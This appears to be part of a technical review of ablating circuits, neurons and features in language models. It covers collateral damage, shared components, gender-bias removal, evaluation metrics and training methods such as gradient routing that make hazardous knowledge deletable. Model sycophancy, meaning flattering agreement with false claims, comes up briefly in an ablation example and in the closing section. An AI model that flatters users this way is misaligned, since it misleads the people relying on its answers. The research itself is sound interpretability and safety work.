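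## What else a cut damages

Collateral damage is the change in a model's behavior on inputs that a cut should not affect. Researchers measure it as the change in loss on those inputs, or in the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. In a typical case, researchers removed a model's sycophancy neurons, and the model could no longer correct false claims.

Some damage comes from components that several tasks share. If the same attention head copies names in one task and colours in another, removing it affects both.

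Features can also overlap within a component, as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions. Removing a direction reduces each feature's squared length by a fraction equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the feature and that direction. A feature at 60 degrees to the removed direction therefore loses a quarter of its squared length.

A cut can even do harm without removing any information, because it can give later layers inputs unlike any in training. Suppose two neurons always carry the same positive value $a$, and a later neuron computes the second minus the first, or zero if that is negative. The later neuron normally outputs zero. Setting the first neuron to zero loses no information, since the second still carries $a$. But the later neuron now outputs $a$, so the components that read it receive an input that never occurred in training.

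Interventions often produce activations that the network would not normally have. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric reason. If a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that patching single coordinates eventually produces points outside the normal region for most shapes, with boxes aligned to the axes as the exception. They also found that three popular methods, including sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, moved real models' activations away from their normal distribution.

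Many of these departures are harmless, because the activation moved in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer. The harmful ones activate pathways that are normally dormant, as in Makelov and colleagues' patching illusion, or change behaviour in ways the test prompts don't reveal. Researchers are still working out how to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases where the harmful interventions are known, to score methods for detecting them.

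### Circuits that share parts

The best-known early evidence of sharing comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the indirect-object task with one called Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium handled both in much the same way, by detecting a repeated word and using it to decide which earlier word to copy. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both.

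The seven heads that differ between the two tasks matter most for cutting. The indirect-object task relied on three inhibition heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. On Colored Objects, these heads were a slight hindrance, as patching them improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. Cutting them should therefore break the indirect-object task but spare Colored Objects, while cutting the shared heads that copy the answer should hurt both. Merullo and colleagues also note that the circuit for completing date ranges in GPT-2 small has essentially nothing in common with the one for indirect objects.

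Two tasks can share a component without sharing a procedure, because the model might need that component for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks, including addition and school science questions, and found that whole-component circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

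Even cutting only the parts unique to one task's circuit usually damaged other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was the exception, where the cut removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Smaller units were more specific to a task, but the neurons in a task's circuit varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

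Larger models may keep different abilities more separate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physics and social reasoning. Removing the top 0.1% of neurons for a task's own domain lowered accuracy by 18% to 26%, depending on the model. Removing matched neurons for other domains lowered it by 2% to 4%. These results are encouraging for removing a whole domain, but less so for removing one task while keeping related tasks intact.

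Removing features can also damage unrelated tasks. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the features for facts about particular countries left accuracy at 93% on translating words and 100% on changing verb forms. But removing the features for verb forms left accuracy at 63% on verb forms, 64% on translation and 73% on country facts, so accuracy fell nearly as much on the unrelated tasks as on the target.

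### Gender bias and factual gender

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) studies a case where the unwanted behaviour is very close to a useful one. A model should complete "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she", because gender is part of what "woman" means. Completing "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" relies on a stereotype.

In both Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, EAP-IG identified one circuit for guessing gender from a stereotype and another for prompts where a pronoun had already given the gender. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and each reproduced much of the model's behavior on the other kind of prompt. In Llama, the stereotype circuit had a faithfulness of 1.0 on the pronoun prompts.

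They then ablated the 50 MLP neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers, as someone trying to remove the bias would. The table shows how often each model preferred the stereotyped answer, and how often it preferred the correct one when the prompt gave enough information to determine it.

| Model and replacement value | Stereotyped answers | Correct factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zeros | 78.8% → 52.5% | 100% → 89.6% |
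| Llama, averages | 78.8% → 68.8% | 100% → 98.9% |
| Olmo, averages | 77.5% → 61.3% | 98.9% → 73.1% |

In Olmo, the cut harmed factual answers more (25.8 points) than stereotyped ones (16.3 points). This would count as a success on a benchmark that measures only stereotyped answers. Part of the apparent improvement may also come from damage to the model's grammar. Ablating just five neurons in Olmo reduced the number of personal pronouns among the model's top ten candidates from 308 to 130 across the stereotyped pronoun prompts, and more of the candidates were verbs, which don't fit the sentence.

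Veloso and Schütze call the two kinds of gender knowledge severely entangled. That description fits Olmo better than Llama, where replacing the neurons with their averages reduced stereotyped answers by 10 points and factual ones by only 1.1. The test was fairly small, though. The percentages are consistent with 80 stereotyped prompts and 182 factual ones, so the 10-point drop would be eight answers.

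In two controls on Llama, ablating 50 random neurons had almost no effect, and ablating 50 neurons that ranked highly only for stereotyped prompts didn't change the share of stereotyped answers at all. This adds to the evidence for sharing: the neurons that carried the bias seem to be largely ones that other gender tasks also use, and there was no separate set to remove.

### How averages hide damage

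If one subject makes up 1% of a test, a cut that makes every answer on that subject wrong lowers the total score by at most one point. TraceRouter's loss of 0.8 points on a test of general knowledge could therefore come from a slight decline in every subject or a near-total loss of knowledge in one small subject.

A benchmark can also miss damage because it measures the wrong thing. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) made 1,000 edits to a model's knowledge, one after another. The MMLU score was 62.75% both before and after, but the model became much worse at distinguishing good evidence from bad. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, also nearly tripled, from 9.8 to 29.0.

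Perplexity has a blind spot of its own, because it averages gains and losses. Suppose a cut lowers the probability of the right token from 0.4 to 0.2 on one prompt and raises it from 0.4 to 0.8 on another. The average loss, and so the perplexity, stays exactly the same. The KL divergence from the original model can't cancel in this way:

$$D(x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, \log \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_{\text{cut}}(t \mid x)}$$

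Here $p$ and $p_{\text{cut}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to token $t$ before and after the cut. The divergence is never negative. If there are only two possible tokens, it is 0.10 on the first prompt and 0.38 on the second. Researchers can compute it on any text because it doesn't require correct answers. But it doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and here it is larger on the prompt where the model's prediction improved.

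The same gap appears in real models. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edits with MEMIT, a method that spreads each change to a fact over several layers, left perplexity close to its original value but shifted the model's predictions, as measured by KL divergence.

### Better checks

Damage tends to be worst close to the target, so that is the best place to look for it. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that after unlearning, a language model's answers changed most on examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the forgotten material. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers by comparing each prediction with that of a model retrained without the deleted images.

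*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) removes memorised passages and then tests the model on particularly useful neighbours, namely other contexts that need the same next word as the removed passage. If the passage ended in "river", the model should still be able to write "river" elsewhere. The paper also measures KL divergence on random contexts and runs ordinary benchmarks. It repeats the checks as 100 edits accumulate, since small side effects can add up.

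Researchers should report the worst damage a cut does as well as the average. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) removed skills from a robot's control model by subtracting weight changes, the task arithmetic method that Li and colleagues used. Removing one skill sometimes lowered the success rate of another by 50 points or more. The average similarity between the skills' weight changes didn't predict how well the other skills survived, so it couldn't replace testing them.

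Tests that use short answers can miss changes that appear in longer text. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) give the original and altered models the same prompts and let both write freely. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes how they differ. Another uses that description to judge which model wrote each new response, and a statistical test discards descriptions that don't help.

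One experiment used a version of Llama-3-8B with ten edited facts. The model's usual yes-or-no scores had barely changed, but its free text often turned to politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits had involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The test confirmed 37 of 50 descriptions on prompts that asked for completions about particular people and subjects.

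The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the same test confirmed none of 135 descriptions on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 on the completion prompts, where the model tended to leave blanks or give vague answers. Those differences were mild. Each description costs about 9 cents to test, so a full run of 200 costs around $18, which is cheap enough to do routinely. But the test is based on typical responses, so it can miss rare failures.

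Finally, a cut needs to be compared with random cuts of the same size. In models that *Circuit Condensation* had trained to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, cutting the circuit lowered median accuracy on indirect objects to 52%, while cutting an equal number of random edges left it at 98%. Judging side effects would require the same comparison on unrelated tasks. If random cuts do as much harm on those tasks, the damage comes from how much was removed, not which parts were chosen.

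Random parts can be a weak control, like the random direction in Jalal-Kamali's test. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* also used a stricter control, a disturbance that lowered the MMLU score slightly more than the edits did. General damage to the model can't explain any harm the edits cause beyond what this disturbance causes.

### Proving that a skill survives

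All these checks test a limited number of inputs. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, instead prove how a cut affects the network's output for every input in a region. In their networks, a skill is present when a certain output is above zero. After making the cut, they use a solver to search the region for an input where the removed skill's output is still above zero or the kept skill fails. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the cut is guaranteed to remove one skill and keep the other throughout the region. The *certified radius* is how far they can enlarge the region before the proof fails.

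| Network | Radius for removal | Radius for the kept skill, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, separate circuits | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 → 0.0996 |
| 16 neurons, entangled circuits | at least 0.6 | 0.0961 → 0.0961 |
| Two hidden layers, 20 neurons | at least 0.5 | 0.0938 → 0.0742 |
| Simplified transformer, 2 heads | 0.0156 | 0.0344 → 0.0125 |

When the circuits are disjoint in a network with one hidden layer, the solver can prove that the cut does no damage to the kept skill. The skill's output is a weighted sum of neurons, so removing neurons whose weight in that sum is zero doesn't change the output for any input. When the circuits overlap, the solver has to measure the damage case by case. There was none in the small entangled network, but the kept skill lost about a fifth of its margin in the deeper network and nearly two thirds in the transformer. The skill still worked in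 the transformer, but smaller disturbances could now break it.

In a network with separate circuits, the cut almost completely stopped the forbidden input from influencing the removed skill's output, but in an entangled network it only reduced the largest possible influence from 63 to 10. The skill counted as removed because its output never rose above zero, even though the information still reached that output.

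Uddin and colleagues also compared cuts with steering. A standard form of steering, based on the difference between average activations, reduced the kept skill's margin as the steering got stronger. In the simplified transformer, the cut removed one skill and preserved the other, but steering did not do both at any strength.

They also prove that no fixed, finite set of tests can guarantee that a skill is gone if the tests check only inputs and outputs. For any such set, there is a network that passes every test but still has the skill on a narrow range of inputs between them. Ordinary training produced three such cases among 160 networks with four or five inputs. The surviving regions made up less than 1.5 millionths of all inputs, so 100,000 random tests would have at least an 86% chance of missing one. Tests could likewise miss damage to the skill meant to be kept if it affected only a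 small region of inputs.

These guarantees are far from practical for large models. The exact method ran out of time on a transformer with 16 numbers per token and two heads, whereas GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token and 144 heads. A standard two-layer transformer with four heads per layer required a looser method, which can miss true guarantees but never gives false ones. It certified removal for embedding changes up to a radius of 0.0091, while an attack broke the claim at 0.03. Swapping even one token for its nearest neighbour moves the embedding by 2.94, more than 300 times the certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reworded prompt.

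A more basic obstacle is that the proof requires an exact definition of the skill, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and nobody has one for a harmful answer.

### Edges, components and fine-tuning

Experiments that compare side effects rarely include edge cuts, fine-tuning and the removal of whole components together. Li and colleagues compared edge cuts with fine-tuning but didn't try removing whole components. Their 12-edge cut also removed much less toxicity than joint fine-tuning did. A fairer comparison would adjust each method until it removed the same amount of toxicity, then measure the damage each caused.

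Ablating smaller units generally works better, as the earlier comparison of whole components with neurons showed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested sparse-autoencoder features against neurons in Gemma-2-2B and found no further advantage for the features. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) found that ablating individual weights worked far better than ablating neurons, but that ordinary gradients were better still at locating what to change. Fine-tuning is therefore more precise, although according to the paper, gradient training tends to disable unwanted abilities without removing them.

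Fine-tuning a model on one task can also damage another task that relies on the same components. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the damage was greater when the two tasks' important components overlapped more. Freezing the shared components during training improved performance on the second task in every case, by between 2% and 84%. Some of that gain may come from changing fewer weights. Freezing an equal number of unshared components would test this.

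## Training models so that behaviours can be separated

All the cuts described so far act on trained models, whose developers did nothing to keep behaviours apart. Researchers can also change training so that a behaviour depends on only a few pathways, or so that unwanted knowledge ends up in parameters they can later delete.

### Condensing a circuit

*Circuit Condensation*, by Sai Adith Senthil Kumar, starts with a trained model and one named behaviour, for which it needs matched reference and counterfactual prompts. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training changes only an *adapter*, a set of extra weights that increases the number of parameters by 1% to 2%. Every edge is open at first, and each round has four steps:

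1. Rank the open edges by estimated importance, using EAP-IG.
2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%. A closed edge carries its value from the counterfactual prompt.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps so that the remaining circuit gives the same output probabilities as the original model.
4. Test the result on new examples. Accept it if accuracy has fallen by at most 5 percentage points, both for the circuit alone and with every edge open, and if perplexity on a general set of prompts has risen by at most 5%. Otherwise restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

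The third step trains the adapter to match the original model's probabilities because training it on the right answers could teach it to solve the task from scratch through the remaining edges.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to four billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models in 30 of 32 settings, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The factor was about 18 for identifying indirect objects and repeating patterns, but only 2.7 for completing Python documentation. Running the same search without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so most of the gain comes from changing the model.

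Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. Eleven were exactly minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of their edges was faithful. One of the others had 12 edges but needed only three.

The more important test for cutting removes the circuit and leaves every other edge open, as already mentioned for indirect objects. The table shows median accuracy for all four behaviours.

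| Behaviour | Before the cut | Circuit cut | Equally many random edges cut | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 99% | 52% | 98% | 50% |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 74% | 22% | 62% | 50% |
| Repeating a pattern | 100% | 0% | 96% | 5% |
| Completing Python documentation | 100% | 0% | 97% | 25% |

The indirect-object test offers two names, so 52% is close to guessing. The other three results are well below chance, probably because the closed edges carry information from a prompt with a different right answer, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer as well as depriving it of information. The indirect-object result is easier to interpret because its counterfactual introduces a third name and doesn't favour either choice. A permanent cut would have to use zeros or averages instead of information from another prompt.

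Senthil Kumar did not test whether the model keeps its other abilities after the cut. Even with every edge open, the training raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by a median of 9% and lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 5 to 7 points. Condensing one behaviour left the circuits for the other three as hard to find as before. This suggests that the training was specific to its target, but the other behaviours could still depend on the edges that a cut would remove.

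It is also unclear whether the adapter moved the behaviour into the small circuit or built a copy there. Several results suggest that it strengthened existing routes. The circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of a random set of the same size. In GPT-2, 17 of the 24 heads in the condensed indirect-object circuit had roles in Wang and colleagues' account. The adapter could not do the task when every edge was closed. But the weights changed, so the same edges may now compute something different.

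Accuracy fell to 52% after the cut even though the old routes were left uncut, which is evidence against a fully working copy on those routes. The old routes may only have been blocked, though, as in the earlier XOR network. The original weights also remain under the adapter, so removing it restores the original model. A direct test would be to cut the same edges in the original model, then retrain both models and compare how quickly the behaviour returns.

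### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on Python code while keeping nearly all weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

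On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Replacing a circuit's parts with their average values severely harmed performance on the task. Each edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight, so it can be cut permanently, which is rarely possible in an ordinary transformer.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only nine of them. Zeroing those nine weights would leave the other 32 connections in place, whereas deleting the neurons and attention channels would remove all 41.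 More complex tasks were less neatly separated; for example, the main parts of a circuit for counting nested brackets had 283 connections.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability. They had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Barez and colleagues also list unstable training as a limitation.

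To partly get around this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. This is a form of steering. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

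Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to decompose. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found circuits for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Ablating 20 chosen neurons typically cut the probability of the expected word to 12% of its original value, while ablating 11 random neurons in one example had almost no effect. Each circuit was found from a single prompt, so it may not cover other wordings.

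### Sparse attention after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with an ordinary trained model and reduce the links between token positions. They give each possible link a gate that is either open or closed:

$$A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \Big[A \odot \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\Big] V$$

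Here $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$ is the probability that the gate allowing position $i$ to read from position $j$ is open. A closed gate sets the attention weight between them to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the limit and eases when it is over.

Only 0.22% of the links stayed active in GPT-2, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The target losses were 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25, which raises perplexity by about 2% and 4%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100 graphics processor.

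After training, circuits that explained 90% of a behaviour needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than in the original models. For copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61. But these tests measured only what a circuit can do alone. Training also reorganised the model, and only 40% to 50% of the most important heads for indirect objects and date ranges were the same before and after. Circuits found in the original model would therefore be a poor guide to what to cut in the new one.

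### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that controls where a model stores a given kind of knowledge. Normally, every training example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments, depending on the example, so that unwanted material mainly changes a part of the network set aside for it. After training, the researchers delete that part.

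A toy example with two weights shows why this can work even when some unwanted examples have no label. Suppose the model's answer to an unwanted question is $a + b$, where both weights start at 0 and training pushes their sum towards 1. We plan to keep $a$ and delete $b$.

- Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting $b$ leaves half the answer.
- If every example has a label and updates only $b$, then $b$ reaches 1 and $a$ stays at 0. Deleting $b$ removes the whole answer.
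- If half the examples have no label, those examples raise both weights while the labelled ones raise only $b$. The weights end at $a = 1/3$ and $b = 2/3$, so a third of the answer remains.

Filtering out the labelled examples would do worse in the last case, because the model would eventually learn the whole answer from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues call the advantage over filtering *absorption*. Once the removable part can handle the unwanted material, it reduces the error on unlabelled examples too, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn them.

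Researchers tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When some of the forest and tree stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than data filtering did, but it also harmed performance on other stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

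Researchers also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of the first eight layers. Deleting that part initially harmed the model more on ordinary text, where the loss rose by 1.94, than on biology text, where it rose by 1.69. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The lasting effect was therefore targeted, but the knowledge was far from completely removed, since the model gave biology tokens only about 17% less probability on average than before.

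### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then treated the data in three ways:

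- Articles labelled as biology ran through the whole model but updated only the removable parameters.
- A random tenth of the other articles ran with the removable parameters set to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model normally, and some of them contained biology that the labels had missed.

The older method blocks gradients at the activations, which also disturbs the learning signal for earlier layers and lets unwanted text update some shared output weights. The newer method calculates all the gradients normally, then discards the updates to protected weights.

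Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two kinds of data filtering. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, where 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less training. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one. The last column shows how many retraining steps brought the loss on biology back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
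|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Remove biology and related articles | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained on it in the time freed by filtering. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it also greatly reduced performance on related subjects. The older routing method was much less efficient, finishing with about the same losses as the first filtered model had after 20% of its training.

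The relearning result is the strongest evidence that masking did more than suppress the knowledge. A model treated with RMU after training recovered in 50 steps, using 13 million tokens of biology text, while the masked model needed 92 million tokens, about two thirds of the biology text in the original training set. However, the masked model's loss on biology at first fell faster than that of the filtered model trained without biology articles, which had equally good general knowledge, and then followed the same course. Some of the removal may therefore have been superficial.

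A separate experiment measured how much knowledge leaked from unlabelled examples. A model with 64 million parameters learned from English and Spanish stories, with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 0.7% of that unlabelled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

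In principle, the method also gives developers a knowledgeable model before deletion and a safer one afterwards, but in the main experiment the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. A looser version had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, so they do not show whether a larger model would lose a dangerous skill. Someone could also supply the missing information in a prompt.

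Newer work has extended the idea:

- *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds a separate removable module for each of several capabilities, so that one trained model can stand in for five models trained on differently filtered data.
- *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes unwanted behaviour into adapters on a frozen model, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning.
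- *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It trains those experts on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, with the aim that the knowledge in the original experts will fade.

### Choosing when to intervene

The methods differ most in when developers must know what they want to remove.

| Method | When the target must be known | Main cost |
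|---|---|---|
| Circuit condensation | Before a short extra training run for each behaviour | Median of 3 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and 9% higher perplexity |
| Sparse weights | After training | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, in training and use |
| Sparse attention | After the extra training | 7 to 14 days on one H100, and 2% to 4% higher perplexity |
| Selective gradient masking | Before the main training run | 5% compute penalty on general knowledge and 38% on related subjects |

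Masking suits subjects that developers can label in advance, such as virology. It is harder to apply to a tendency like sycophancy, which may appear only after training and has no obvious body of text to label. Developers can start condensation once someone has noticed such a behaviour, but they need matched prompts that isolate it, and the published tests cover only single-token predictions. With sparse weights and sparse attention, developers can wait longest to choose a target, but they still have to find the circuit and check that cutting it stops the behaviour.
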